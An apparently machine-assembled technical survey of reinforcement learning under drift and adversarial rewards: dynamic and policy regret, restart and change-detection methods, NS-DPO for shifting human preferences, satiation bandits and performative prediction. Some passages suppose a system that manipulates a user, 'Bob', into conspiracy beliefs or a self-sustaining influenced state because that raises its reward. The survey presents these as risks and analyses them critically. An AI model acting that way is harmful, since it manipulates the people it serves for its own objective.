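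The algorithm's dynamic regret is at most of order S^(1/3) A^(1/3) V^(1/3) H T^(2/3), up to logarithms, where V bounds the total change in rewards and transitions. Mao and colleagues also prove that every algorithm's worst-case regret is at least of this order with H^(2/3) in place of H, so T^(2/3) is the best possible rate for episodic problems with arbitrary drift. At a million steps, T^(3/4) is about 3 times as large as T^(2/3).

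A lower bound of order T^(2/3) also holds for the continuing setting that SWUCRL2-CW addresses. Earlier work by Ortner and colleagues reaches this rate under gradual drift, but only if the designer knows in advance how much the MDP will change in each interval.

RestartQ-UCB needs the total budget as an input. A second version, Double-Restart Q-UCB, learns a suitable restart schedule as it runs, which adds a term of order T^(3/4) to the bound. In simulations, Mao and colleagues found that RestartQ-UCB collected about as much reward as a leading alternative in 0.18 per cent of the computing time.

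### MASTER and the dispute over detecting change

Wei and Luo's MASTER (2021) reaches T^(2/3) regret without knowing the budget. It runs many copies of an existing algorithm for problems that don't change, switches between them, and restarts when it detects a change. Mao and colleagues call its guarantees compelling but note that it uses a lot of memory and that its bound has H^(5/3) where theirs has H.

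Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, question whether MASTER works in practice. MASTER detects change only indirectly, by checking whether the results are still consistent with the regret guarantee its copies would have in a fixed environment. Gerogiannis and co-authors reported in 2025 that this check can take an unrealistic number of episodes to detect a change, even in favourable cases, and that MASTER did far worse than other methods as a result.

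A rough calculation makes this plausible. If the environment has changed only a few times, the bound for MASTER over n episodes is about √(SAH⁵n). With S = 10 states, A = 2 actions and H = 10 steps per episode, this is √(2,000,000 × n). Suppose that after a change the agent loses 5 of a possible 10 points per episode. Its total loss exceeds the bound only after 80,000 episodes, even without the constants and logarithms.

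This criticism doesn't contradict Wei and Luo's theorem, which describes how regret grows over very long runs. But the critics have a competing method, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

### Looking for changes directly

That competing method, DARLING, is for environments that stay the same between abrupt changes. It also uses an existing algorithm for fixed environments as its base learner. From time to time, DARLING runs a probing episode, in which the agent chooses actions at random and records the rewards and the next states. One test checks for a shift in the average rewards and another for a shift in the transitions. If either test finds a shift, DARLING restarts the base learner from scratch. The base learner doesn't learn from the probing episodes, because its guarantee generally relies on data from its own choices.

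With N changes over T episodes, DARLING's dynamic regret is at most of order √(SAH³NT), up to logarithmic factors. Gerogiannis and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order, which they believe is the first for this setting. These results are consistent with the T^(2/3) lower bound because, as in the bandit case, a few jumps are easier to track than many small steps.

The upper bound assumes that changes are far enough apart for the tests to collect enough data, and that random probing reaches every relevant state with at least some minimum probability. Some condition like the second is necessary because no algorithm can detect a change in a part of the environment it never visits.

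In tests with 50,000 episodes, DARLING earned the most reward of all the methods under abrupt changes and did well under gradual drift. The test problems were "combination locks", in which the agent finds a large reward only after a long series of correct actions. DARLING took 0.41 milliseconds per episode on the smaller type of problem, compared with 1.35 for MASTER.

These results don't show that the detection works as intended, since almost all of the experiments violate the theorem's assumptions. In the hardest test, the environment changes about every 76 episodes. For a problem with twenty state–action pairs and ten steps per episode, the formula for the probing rate would put the first probing episode after about 3,700 episodes. If the test problems are close to this size, DARLING can't be reacting to each change, and some of its advantage may come from a better base learner.

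### Forgetting less at each restart

*Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) proposes three changes to RestartQ-UCB that keep its structure but aim to make its restarts less wasteful.

A partial restart raises each Q-value only by as much as the true value could have risen given the variation budgets, instead of raising it to the maximum. The agent therefore retains information about which actions were very poor. This requires knowing the budgets.

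An adaptive restart happens only when it seems likely to increase the total reward. The algorithm compares the agent's reward when it was first learning, its reward now, and its best reward so far, each measured over a window of the same length. Suppose these figures are 20, 85 and 100, and there is time for ten more windows. Carrying on would bring 850. Restarting would bring 20 while the agent relearns and then 9 × 100, for a total of 920, so the algorithm restarts. If the agent were currently earning 95 per window, carrying on would bring 950, so the algorithm would not restart.

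A selective restart changes only the Q-values along the path that led to a surprising result.

Nonaka and colleagues report that their modified versions of RestartQ-UCB reduced dynamic regret by 74 per cent on randomly generated MDPs and by 91 per cent on a combination lock, compared with the original algorithm. These results come from two artificial environments, and the lock suits partial restarts particularly well because its rewards are rare. RestartQ-UCB's T^(2/3) guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to the modified versions.

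### Drift with a simple structure

The lower bounds apply when the transitions can change in any way that fits within the budget. Real drift may be more regular. When it rains, for example, traffic slows on many roads at once. In *Optimal Regret Bounds via Low-Rank Structured Variation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Dam assumes that a small number K of such factors cause most of the change in the transitions, apart from occasional local shocks. Each factor has a fixed pattern of effects, and only its strength varies over time. The algorithm, SVUCRL, estimates the patterns, forecasts the strengths and widens its confidence regions only where it finds a lot of change.

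Dam proves a regret bound whose main terms grow as √T, including a term D_max √(KT) for the structured drift. These terms grow much more slowly than T^(2/3), which is possible because the assumption rules out the worst cases. But the bound also includes the reward and transition budgets multiplied by the length of the longest episode (the longest time between two plans). If episodes can last √T steps, the overall rate is √T only when the budgets stay fixed as the run gets longer. Dam reports no experiments, so it is unclear how well real drift fits the assumption.

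The main results compare as follows:

| Method | Kind of drift | Needs the budgets? | Growth of the regret bound | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWUCRL2-CW (Cheung and colleagues) | Any within the budgets | Yes; Bandit-over-RL doesn't | T^(3/4) | Simulations |
| RestartQ-UCB (Mao and colleagues) | Any within the budget | Yes | T^(2/3) | Simulations |
| MASTER (Wei and Luo) | Any within the budget, or jumps | No | T^(2/3), or √T for a fixed number of jumps | Poor results, according to its critics |
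| DARLING (Gerogiannis and colleagues) | Jumps | No | √T for a fixed number of jumps | Best in its designers' simulations |
| SVUCRL (Dam) | A few shared factors and rare shocks | No | √T if the budgets stay fixed | None |

### Tracking human preferences in training data

The same ideas apply when the changing reward function represents people's preferences. Developers often tune a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which someone has marked the better one. Collecting these judgements can take a long time, and people's views may change meanwhile. Standard methods treat old and new judgements alike, so a change of mind looks like random error.

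Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt a standard method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). It relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers response a to response a′ depends on the difference between their rewards. If the difference is 1, for example, the person picks the better response 73 per cent of the time. Son and colleagues let the reward change over time, so that for a prompt x at time t

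P(a preferred to a′) = σ( r(x, a, t) − r(x, a′, t) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

NS-DPO multiplies the weight of each judgement by a factor γ for every time step that has passed, as discounted bandit learners do. With γ = 0.95, a judgement 20 steps older than the newest has 36 per cent of the newest one's weight, and one 50 steps older has 8 per cent.

For a simplified class of models, Son and colleagues prove that the tuned model falls short of the best one for present preferences by at most order d × B^(1/2) × n^(−1/4), up to logarithms, where d is the number of parameters, B is a variation budget for the best parameters and n is the number of judgements. Halving this bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times for standard methods when preferences don't change. The bound covers only the shortfall on present preferences, whereas dynamic regret adds up losses over a whole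 run.

Son and colleagues tested the method on the language model Llama-2-7b-chat, using data with simulated drift over 100 time steps. They measured how often the tuned model ranked two responses in the same order as the newest preferences. Guessing would match that order 50 per cent of the time.

In one experiment, answers to survey questions shifted gradually from typical American opinions to typical German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO scored above 60 per cent, while standard methods scored about 55. Adding the date to each prompt, so that the model could learn the trend, made little difference.

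In other experiments, Son and colleagues used automatic scoring models to make the judgements and switched from one model to another partway through. NS-DPO outperformed standard methods by up to 20 percentage points when the switch came late and flipped most judgements. When the drift was weak or absent, it did about as well as ordinary DPO. For a gradual shift from helpfulness to safety, it led by over 10 points.

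These experiments show that discounting helps when old judgements are out of date and the designer chooses γ well. In the helpfulness and safety experiments, the formula for γ used the time of the switch, which a developer would not normally know. None of the data came from people whose views had changed.

Son and colleagues attribute preference drift to outside causes, such as new information and cultural trends. Their method, NS-DPO, gives the most weight to the latest judgements, whatever caused them to differ from earlier ones. Suppose an earlier version of the system had turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist while the developer was still collecting his judgements. NS-DPO would give less weight to his judgements from before the change and tune the next version to his preferences as a conspiracy theorist.

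## Adversarial rewards and adversaries that react

The bounds so far depend on a variation budget. The adversarial setting has no such budget, so the rewards can take any values between 0 and 1 in any round, as if an opponent, called the adversary, had chosen them to make the learner fail. The adversary is a device for proving worst-case results, and the real source of the rewards need not be hostile.

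Since no learner can guarantee low dynamic regret without a budget, the usual comparison is with the best single action:

external regret = max over a of [ sum of r_t(a) ] − sum of r_t(a_t),

where both sums run over all T rounds and the result is averaged over the learner's random choices.

The learner has to choose at random because an adversary could predict a deterministic program. With two actions, the adversary could work out which one the program will take in each round, then assign that action a reward of 0 and the other a reward of 1. The learner would earn nothing, while always taking one of the two actions would earn at least T/2 over T rounds.

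### One exponential-weights update

Exp3, the learner inside the restart method Rexp3, keeps a weight for each action and takes each action with a probability proportional to its weight. (The original version also gives every action a small minimum probability, which the example below leaves out.) If the learner takes an action that had probability p and receives reward r, it multiplies that action's weight by

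exp( γ × r / (K × p) ),

where K is the number of actions and γ is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The other weights stay the same.

Suppose there are two actions with weights 4 and 1, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and γ is 0.1. A reward of 1 has the following effect:

| Action taken | Its weight is multiplied by | New weights | New probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | exp(0.0625) = 1.06 | 4.26 and 1 | 0.81 and 0.19 |
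| Action 2 | exp(0.25) = 1.28 | 4 and 1.28 | 0.76 and 0.24 |

The same reward raises the weight of action 2 more because the formula divides by p. The exponent for action 2 is four times as large, but the learner takes it only a quarter as often. If both actions always gave a reward of 1, both exponents would grow by 0.05 per round on average. The weights therefore track the total reward each action would have given, even though the learner sees only one reward per round.

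*Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) explains that the unavoidable external regret is of order √(KT) with bandit feedback, where the learner sees only the reward of the action it chose. With full feedback, where the learner sees the rewards of all actions after each round, it is of order √(T log K). The √(KT) rate is the same as for reward distributions that never change. Arbitrary change adds so little regret only because the comparison action has to stay the same.

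### Adversarial rewards in MDPs

In an adversarial MDP, the reward function can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, but the transitions stay fixed. The comparison is with the best single policy for the whole run. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour introduced this model in 2009 with an algorithm that runs a separate full-feedback learner in every state. Rosenberg and Mansour (2019), in *Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes*, list the results that followed and add their own:

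| Result | Are the transitions known? | What the learner sees | Regret bound, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2009) | Yes | The whole reward function | τ²√T |
| Neu and co-authors (2010) | Yes | Only the rewards it received | H²√(AT)/α |
| Neu and co-authors (2012) | No | The whole reward function | HSA√T |
| Zimin and Neu (2013) | Yes | Only the rewards it received | √(HSAT) |
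| Rosenberg and Mansour | No | The whole reward function | HS√(AT) |

S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the length of an episode. T is the number of episodes, except in the first row, where it is the number of steps. The mixing time τ is how long a policy takes to settle into its long-run pattern of visits to states, and α is the minimum, over all policies and states, of the probability that the policy reaches the state. If any policy hardly ever reaches some state, α is tiny and the 2010 bound is very weak.

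Rosenberg and Mansour's algorithm applies the exponential-weights update to whole policies. It represents a policy by its occupancy measure, the probability that each combination of state, action and next state occurs during an episode. For example, if a policy reaches a state half the time and takes a certain action there 40 per cent of the time, that state-action pair has probability 0.2. The expected reward of an episode is the sum of each probability times its reward, as it is in a bandit, where the probabilities are those of the actions.

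After each episode, the algorithm multiplies every entry of the occupancy measure by exp(η × reward), where η is the learning rate. The resulting numbers usually don't correspond to any policy. For instance, the chance of entering a state may no longer equal the chance of leaving it. The algorithm therefore replaces them with the closest valid occupancy measure, allowing any transitions that are reasonably consistent with the data. Since the transitions never change, it can use all its past data to estimate them.

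The loss in an episode of H steps is at most H, so the bound HS√(AT) is informative only when T exceeds S²A. With 50 states and two actions, that means more than 5,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The bound's growth rate in T and A is the best possible.

These results require fixed transitions. Jin (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, notes that if an adversary also controls the transitions, no algorithm can keep regret growing more slowly than T. Jin's algorithm has regret of order √T + C, up to logarithms, where C measures how adversarial the transitions are over the whole run. The regret stays of order √T if C is no larger than √T, but C can be as large as T.

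The results also require rewards that don't react to the agent. According to the survey *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), work from 2009 showed that regret can grow more slowly than T only if this condition holds.

### What the learner would have earned

An oblivious adversary fixes all rewards in advance, while an adaptive one may set them in response to the learner's past actions. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, give the example of an investor who holds one stock at a time. An investor trading small sums doesn't move the market and so faces an oblivious adversary, but a fund large enough to move prices faces an adaptive one.

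To cover both cases, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, let the reward in round t depend on every action so far, which we can write as r_t(a_1, …, a_t). (They use losses, which are rewards subtracted from 1 here.) In this notation, external regret gives the comparison action a credit for

sum over t of r_t(a_1, …, a_{t−1}, a).

The adversary responds to the actions the learner really took, but the reward is for action a. Nobody could have earned this total, since it would require secretly taking one action while the adversary reacted to another. Arora and colleagues propose comparing the learner with what a would have earned if the learner had taken it from the start:

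policy regret = max over a of [ sum of r_t(a, …, a) ] − sum of r_t(a_1, …, a_t),

again averaged over the learner's random choices. If the adversary is oblivious, past actions make no difference and the two kinds of regret are equal.

Against an adaptive adversary, a learner can have low external regret even if it earns little. Suppose that whenever the learner takes a certain action, the adversary sets the reward of every action to 0 in the next round. A learner that keeps taking this action earns nothing from the second round on. Its external regret stays constant after the first round because, given the same history, every other action would also have earned nothing.

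This difference can make published guarantees misleading. Exp3 has a regret bound of order √T even against adaptive adversaries, but Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues point out that the bound is on external regret.

### The first-move trap

No learner can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T against every adaptive adversary. Arora and colleagues prove this with an adversary that reacts only to the first action.

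With two actions, the learner must take one of them in the first round with probability at least 1/2. The adversary knows the algorithm, so it knows which one. If the learner takes that action first, the adversary sets the reward of both actions to 0 for the rest of the run, and otherwise it sets them to 1.

The learner falls into the trap with probability at least 1/2 and then loses 1 in every later round. Always taking the other action would have avoided this, so the policy regret is at least about T/2. The external regret is zero because, from the second round on, both actions earn the same whatever happened in the first round.

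Better exploration wouldn't help, because the learner discovers the trap only by falling into it and can't later undo the first move. A guarantee therefore has to assume that the effects of mistakes fade over time.

Exp3 can also fail without making an irreversible mistake. Arora and colleagues describe an adversary that runs a copy of Exp3 on the learner's history and sets the loss of each action equal to the copy's probability of taking it. When the learner uses Exp3, its probabilities even out, so with two actions it loses about half a point per round. If the learner always took action 1, the copy would receive losses only for action 1 and become less and less likely to take it, so the learner's loss would shrink towards zero.

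### Holding each action for a block

One way to rule out permanent traps is to assume that the adversary has a memory of m rounds, so the reward depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. A memory of one round is enough to model a fixed commission for switching stocks, or Bob, whose preferences depend only on the system's last action.

Arora and colleagues show how to turn an ordinary bandit algorithm into one with low policy regret against such an adversary. They divide the run into blocks of Δ rounds, where Δ > m. The base algorithm picks one action for each block, and the learner repeats it throughout the block. The base algorithm then receives the block's average reward as if it were the reward for a single round, and continues to the next block without restarting.

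Only the first m rounds of a block can reflect actions from earlier blocks. From round m + 1 on, the adversary remembers only the current action, so the reward is the same as if the learner had taken that action from the start. In those later rounds, external regret credits a comparison action with the reward it would have earned.

The policy regret then has two main parts:

- **Regret of the base algorithm.** It plays T/Δ rounds, and each counts for Δ real ones. If its external regret over J rounds is at most C√J, this part is at most Δ × C√(T/Δ) = C√(TΔ).
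- **Error at the start of each block.** In each of the T/Δ blocks, the credited reward can differ from the true one by at most 1 in each of the first m rounds. This adds at most mT/Δ.

A few leftover rounds at the end add at most Δ. Longer blocks increase the first part and reduce the second. With Δ = T^(1/3)/C^(2/3), the first part is C^(2/3) T^(2/3) and the second is m times as large, so the policy regret is at most about

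(m + 1) × C^(2/3) × T^(2/3).

So a learner with √T external regret becomes one with T^(2/3) policy regret. For Exp3, the constant C in the external regret bound is √(7K log K), or about 3.1 with two actions. Over a million rounds, the blocks are then 47 rounds long. Against an adversary with a memory of one round, the policy regret bound is about 43,000, or 0.043 per round, while the external regret bound for ordinary Exp3 is about 3,100.

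The designer doesn't need to know the memory length m, but knowing it allows a lower bound. When m is ten, blocks of 47 rounds give a bound of about 235,000. Blocks of about 345 rounds lower it to 87,000, because the first ten rounds make up a much smaller share of each block.

The base algorithm's guarantee has to hold against adaptive adversaries because the average reward of a block still depends partly on the action in the previous block. If the designer knows m, the learner can exclude the first m rewards of each block from the average, and a guarantee against oblivious adversaries is then enough.

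The same method works when the comparison strategy may switch actions a fixed number of times, provided the base algorithm has a guarantee against such strategies. In each case, the learner competes only with strategies that keep the same action for long periods. A strategy that alternates between two actions every round could earn much more without affecting the policy regret defined above.

### Why T^(2/3) is the best possible rate

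Even a small reaction by the adversary can force regret of order T^(2/3). Suppose the rewards are oblivious, but the learner loses 1 whenever it changes its action. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues construct a hard case with two actions whose rewards follow the same random walk, moving up or down by about 1 each round. But one action's reward is always higher by T^(−1/3), which is 0.01 for a million rounds.

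A learner can estimate the gap between the two actions only by switching and seeing how much the reward changes, because while it stays with one action it sees only the random walk. The walk also moves by about 1 during each switch, so detecting a gap of 0.01 takes about 1/0.01² = 10,000 switches, for a total penalty of 10,000. A learner that switches much less can't tell which action is better and loses up to 0.01 per round, which also adds up to thousands. In general, the switching penalty and the loss from choosing the worse action are both of order T^(2/3).

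In this construction, rewards can leave their required range of 0 to 1, because a random walk of a million steps drifts about 1,000 from its start. Dekel and colleagues fix this by linking each round to an earlier one, not always the previous one. To find the earlier round, they write the round number in binary and change its last 1 to 0. The value for round 180, for example, is the value for round 176 plus a random step. Each value in a run of a million rounds is then the sum of at most 20 steps, so almost all values stay in range if the steps are small. Each switch still gives the agent only a little information about the gap.

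In the worst case, regret including switching costs is provably at least K^(1/3) T^(2/3)/(100 log₂ T). With two actions (K = 2) and a million rounds (T = 10^6), this bound is only about 6, so it is much more useful for showing how fast regret grows than how large it is.

*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) determines the remaining logarithmic factor. With switching costs, the best possible regret is of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3) divided by (log(2 + T/K))^(2/3), as long as this is less than T, so simple blocks are not quite optimal. In the example with a million rounds, the divisor is about 5.6, before constants. Gan's algorithm switches at random times within each block and gives more weight to rewards just before and after a switch, where changes that affect both actions are more likely to cancel out. The result doesn't cover other kinds of reaction.

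With full feedback, regret under switching costs is only of order √T, because the learner can compare actions without switching. But full feedback doesn't help against every adversary with a short memory. In *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (Feng and Loh, 2018), each reward combines a score for the previous action with a penalty for switching. The learner sees the reward every action would earn now, but all these rewards include the same score for the previous action. It never sees the score a different previous action would have produced, so it is in much the same position as a bandit learner.

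The best possible growth rates for policy regret are as follows, up to logarithms:

| What the reward can depend on | Full feedback | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The current action | √T | √T |
| The current action, with a charge for switching | √T | T^(2/3) |
| The current action and the last m actions | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| All actions so far | T | T |

Dekel and colleagues also apply their lower bound to MDPs. A bandit with switching costs is an MDP in which the state is the previous action, so their T^(2/3) lower bound on regret holds for adversarial MDPs that have bandit feedback and never reset. The √T results for episodic MDPs don't contradict this, since every episode starts from the same state and changing the policy between episodes incurs no switching cost.

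### When the two regrets conflict

Policy regret takes the adversary's reaction into account. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that against some adversaries, no learner can have both low policy regret and low external regret.

In the simplest version of their construction, there are two actions, 0 and 1, and the reward depends on the last three actions. It is 1/2 if all three were 1, it is 1 if the learner took action 1 twice and then action 0, and otherwise it is 0. Over a long run, three simple strategies have these results:

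| Actions | Total reward | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | T/2 | T/2 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, repeated | T/3 | 0 | T/6 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | T/2 |

Always taking action 1 earns the most, but its external regret is high because in each round, after two 1s, taking action 0 would have earned 1 instead of 1/2. The learner can get this gain at most once every three rounds, since it must then take action 1 twice, earning nothing, before it can earn again. Always taking action 0 earns nothing, yet its external regret is zero because no single change of action would have earned anything.

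The conflict applies to every strategy. Each time the learner takes action 1 for a third time in a row, it adds 1/2 to its external regret against action 0. To keep external regret low, it must rarely do this, so nearly all its reward must come from taking action 0 after two 1s. Each such reward takes three rounds, which limits the total to about T/3 and makes the policy regret at least about T/6. (The paper's proof gives T/2, which the second strategy in the table contradicts, but the theorem needs only a loss proportional to T.)

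Arora and colleagues argue that such adversaries are unlikely in practice, because the other side usually pursues its own interests instead of trying to increase the learner's regret. They consider a repeated game in which both players use algorithms with low external regret. If the algorithms are also stable, meaning that their choices depend only slightly on the last few moves, both players also have low policy regret. Exp3 and its full-feedback relative, multiplicative weights, are both stable. In a game of a million rounds, changing the last ten moves that multiplicative weights observed would shift its probabilities by at most about 0.01 in total. An opponent using it would therefore have acted almost the same if the learner had spent those ten rounds on the comparison action.

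However, this result uses a version of policy regret that replaces only the learner's last m actions in each round. For an opponent with a memory of m rounds, that is the same as replacing all of them. An opponent running Exp3 or multiplicative weights has no such memory limit, so many small responses can add up. It might barely react to ten moves but behave very differently after 100,000, and this version of regret doesn't account for that.

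*Online Markov Decision Processes with Non-oblivious Strategic Adversary* (2021) accounts for the opponent's longer-term response in MDPs. It evaluates each fixed policy by the losses that would result from using it, and assumes that the opponent gradually settles on its best response to any policy the agent keeps using. The regret bound depends on how quickly the opponent settles.

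## Models in which past actions change the reward

An adaptive adversary may react to the learner in any way, but people usually react more predictably. If a song gets duller each time someone hears it, a learner can measure how quickly this happens and plan around it. Several groups of researchers have therefore proposed specific rules for how past actions change the reward. Their guarantees depend on the rule, especially on whether repeating an action lowers or raises its reward.

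### Actions that wear out or improve with use

In the simplest models, an action's mean reward depends only on how many times the learner has taken it, so action a has mean reward μ_a(n) the nth time the learner takes it. In a rotting bandit, μ_a(n) falls or stays level as n grows, as when people permanently tire of an advertisement. In a rising bandit, it rises or stays level, as when a skill improves with practice.

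Both are "rested" bandits, in which an action's reward changes only when the agent takes that action. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2020) contrasts these with "restless" bandits, whose rewards drift from outside, whatever the agent does.

In a rotting bandit, an action's reward decreases as the learner chooses it more often. A learner that knows these reward curves can maximize its total reward over T rounds by always choosing the action with the highest next reward. Because rewards only decrease, this greedy rule collects the T largest rewards across all actions.

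The greedy rule can fail badly in a rising bandit. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0.01 the first time, 0.02 the second time and so on up to a maximum of 1. A greedy learner never takes the second action and gets a total reward of 500 over 1,000 rounds. Always taking the second action would give about 950.

When each action's reward rises with use and the curves are known, taking some single action in every round is optimal. If a plan mixes actions a and b, and the last reward from a is at least as high as the last reward from b, replacing each use of b with another use of a would give at least as much reward. Policy regret is a demanding standard here because it compares the learner with a plan that no other plan can beat. Heidari, Kearns and Roth proved policy regret bounds for both rising and rotting bandits in 2016.

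In a rising bandit with unknown reward curves, the best action can look bad for so long that any learner risks a large loss. Suppose that over T rounds the first action always gives a reward of 0.5, while the second gives 0 for its first T/3 uses and then either always 1 or always 0. A learner that uses the second action fewer than T/3 times loses at least T/6 if the reward would have risen to 1, and one that completes those T/3 uses loses at least T/6 if the reward stays at 0. Choosing at random between these strategies still leaves an expected loss of at least T/12 in one of the cases, so any useful guarantee has to assume a limit on how late an action's rewards can start.

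### Satiation and recovery

People often recover from having had too much of something. Liu and colleagues call their model of this a rebounding bandit. Each action has a satiation level s, which starts at zero and follows the rule

- s becomes c × (s + 1) if the learner has just taken the action,
- s becomes c × s if it has not,

plus some random noise. The number c, between 0 and 1, is the share of satiation that carries over to the next round. The action's reward is b − h × s, where b is its reward when fresh and h measures how much satiation hurts.

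One of the paper's examples shows how greedy choices can go wrong over a horizon of three rounds. A system can play song A, which is worth 1 when fresh, or song B, which is worth 1.75. For both songs, h is 1, half of B's satiation carries over each round, and there is no noise.

| Round | Greedy choice | Reward | Better plan | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 1.75 | B | 1.75 |
| 2 | B | 1.25 | A | 1.00 |
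| 3 | A or B | 1.00 | B | 1.50 |
| Total | | 4.00 | | 4.25 |

In the second round, playing B would still earn 0.25 more than playing A, but resting B lets its reward recover by more than that. Dynamic regret nevertheless ranks the greedy plan above the better plan. The greedy plan has zero dynamic regret because it takes the action with the highest immediate reward in every round. The better plan has a dynamic regret of 0.25 because it plays A instead of B in the second round.

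If all the actions share the same b, c and h and there is no noise, greedy choices are optimal and play the actions in rotation. When the actions differ, the search for the best plan grows exponentially with the horizon, so Liu and colleagues plan in blocks of w rounds. This loses little reward because satiation fades. The satiation left over from earlier blocks is at most c/(1 − c), and its effect shrinks by a factor of c each round, so it can lower the total reward of a new block by at most h × c/(1 − c)². With c = 0.5 and h = 1, that is 2 points per block. Planning 100 rounds at a time over 10,000 rounds then loses at most 200 points, or 0.02 a round.

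In a simulation with five actions and 30 rounds, computing the full plan took 27 minutes. Plans for up to 15 rounds at a time took less than two seconds and earned a similar total reward.

A learner that doesn't know the satiation rule has to estimate it. The algorithm Explore-Estimate-Plan takes each action many times in a row, fits c and h to the decline in reward, and then plans with the estimates. Its regret is at most of order K^(1/2) T^(2/3) log T for K actions, but it is measured against a weaker strategy than the one in policy regret. At the start of every block of w rounds, that strategy begins from the satiation levels the learner has produced and follows the best schedule for that block. When w = 1, this is the comparison under which the greedy plan above has zero regret. Setting w = T would compare the learner with the best plan for the whole run, but the theorem covers only w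 up to T^(2/3).

Liu and colleagues treat the reward as the user's enjoyment, which makes this one of the few models where a higher score is meant to be better for the person. Satiation lowers the reward, so the system gains nothing by wearing the user out, and in the long run it offers variety. The learning phase is worse for the user, because in a run of a million rounds with five songs, the algorithm would start by playing each song about 2,000 times in a row.

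### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that thinks an applicant may default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative, because they affect the outcome they are about. In their framework, each model produces its own distribution of data. The usual practice of retraining on new data then follows the rule

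next model = the model with the lowest loss on the data that the current model produced.

A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data doesn't change it. But it isn't necessarily the best model to deploy, because another model might have a lower loss on the data that its own deployment would produce. The model with the lowest loss when each model is judged on its own data is called performatively optimal.

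Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with biased coins. There are two kinds of coin, one that tends to land heads and a mirror image that tends to land tails. For the first kind, the forecaster announces a chance of heads of 0.5 + f, and the true chance is

0.5 + 0.2 + 0.25f,

where 0.2 is the coin's own bias and 0.25 is the strength of the forecast's effect (both numbers chosen here for illustration). The loss is the squared error. Retraining sets the next f to 0.2 + 0.25 times the current one, so starting from zero it produces 0.2, 0.25, 0.2625 and so on towards 0.267.

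| Forecaster | Forecast of heads | True chance of heads | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First retraining | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.190 |
| Stable | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.170 |

The optimal forecast overstates the chance of heads by 10 percentage points, but it has a lower expected error than the stable forecast, which is accurate. Overstating the chance makes the coin land heads more often, and a more biased coin is easier to predict. A bank with the same objective could reduce its expected error by pushing risky borrowers closer to certain default.

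The objective here is the predictor's loss rather than welfare or revenue. A lower loss means that the predictions fit what happened more closely, but the outcome may not have been good for anyone.

### When retraining settles down

Retraining can also cycle forever. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower. No forecast is stable under this rule. If the forecast starts at 1, every outcome is 0, so retraining moves the forecast to 0. Every outcome is then 1, so retraining moves the forecast back to 1.

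Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if three quantities satisfy

ε < m/β.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data distribution can move when the model changes by one unit. Movement here means the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that probability must be shifted to turn one distribution into the other. The minimum curvature of the loss function, m, determines how sharply the loss must rise as the model moves away from the best one for the data. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change.

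Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/m. In the coin example, the distance falls to a quarter each time, so five rounds reduce it about a thousandfold. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. This can happen even when the predictions have only a tiny effect on the data, if the loss has no minimum curvature.

Stable and optimal models are also close together when the effect is weak. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/m, where L limits how much the loss can change as the data change. So when people react little to the forecasts, a forecaster who can only retrain can still get close to the optimal model.

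### Policies that produce their own environment

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to MDPs. When the agent adopts a policy π, the environment responds with a reward function r_π and a transition function P_π. Write V(π; π′) for the expected total reward of policy π in the environment that π′ has produced, with later rewards discounted. A policy π is

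- stable if no policy has a higher value than V(π; π) in the environment that π produced,
- optimal if no policy π′ has a higher value V(π′; π′) in its own environment.

Once the environment has settled, a stable policy has no external regret and an optimal policy has no policy regret.

The example of Bob shows that a stable policy can be far from optimal. If the system always does nothing, Bob stays natural, and doing nothing gives the higher reward (+10 versus −100). If the system always influences him, Bob becomes influenced, and influence gives the higher reward (+100 versus −100). Both policies are therefore stable, but only constant influence is optimal. Except on the first step, when Bob is still natural, it yields 100 per step, compared with 10 for doing nothing.

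Now suppose that the system influences Bob with probability p at each step, so that he is under its influence a fraction p of the time. The average reward is then 10 − 110p for doing nothing and −100 + 200p for influencing him, which is higher if p exceeds about 0.35. If a designer retrains on data from a system that influenced Bob 30 per cent of the time, the new system will leave him alone. If the Bob in the data was influenced 40 per cent of the time, the new system will always influence him. Trivedi and colleagues warn that a newly deployed system can shift people from one self-sustaining pattern to another, which may be worse and hard to leave.

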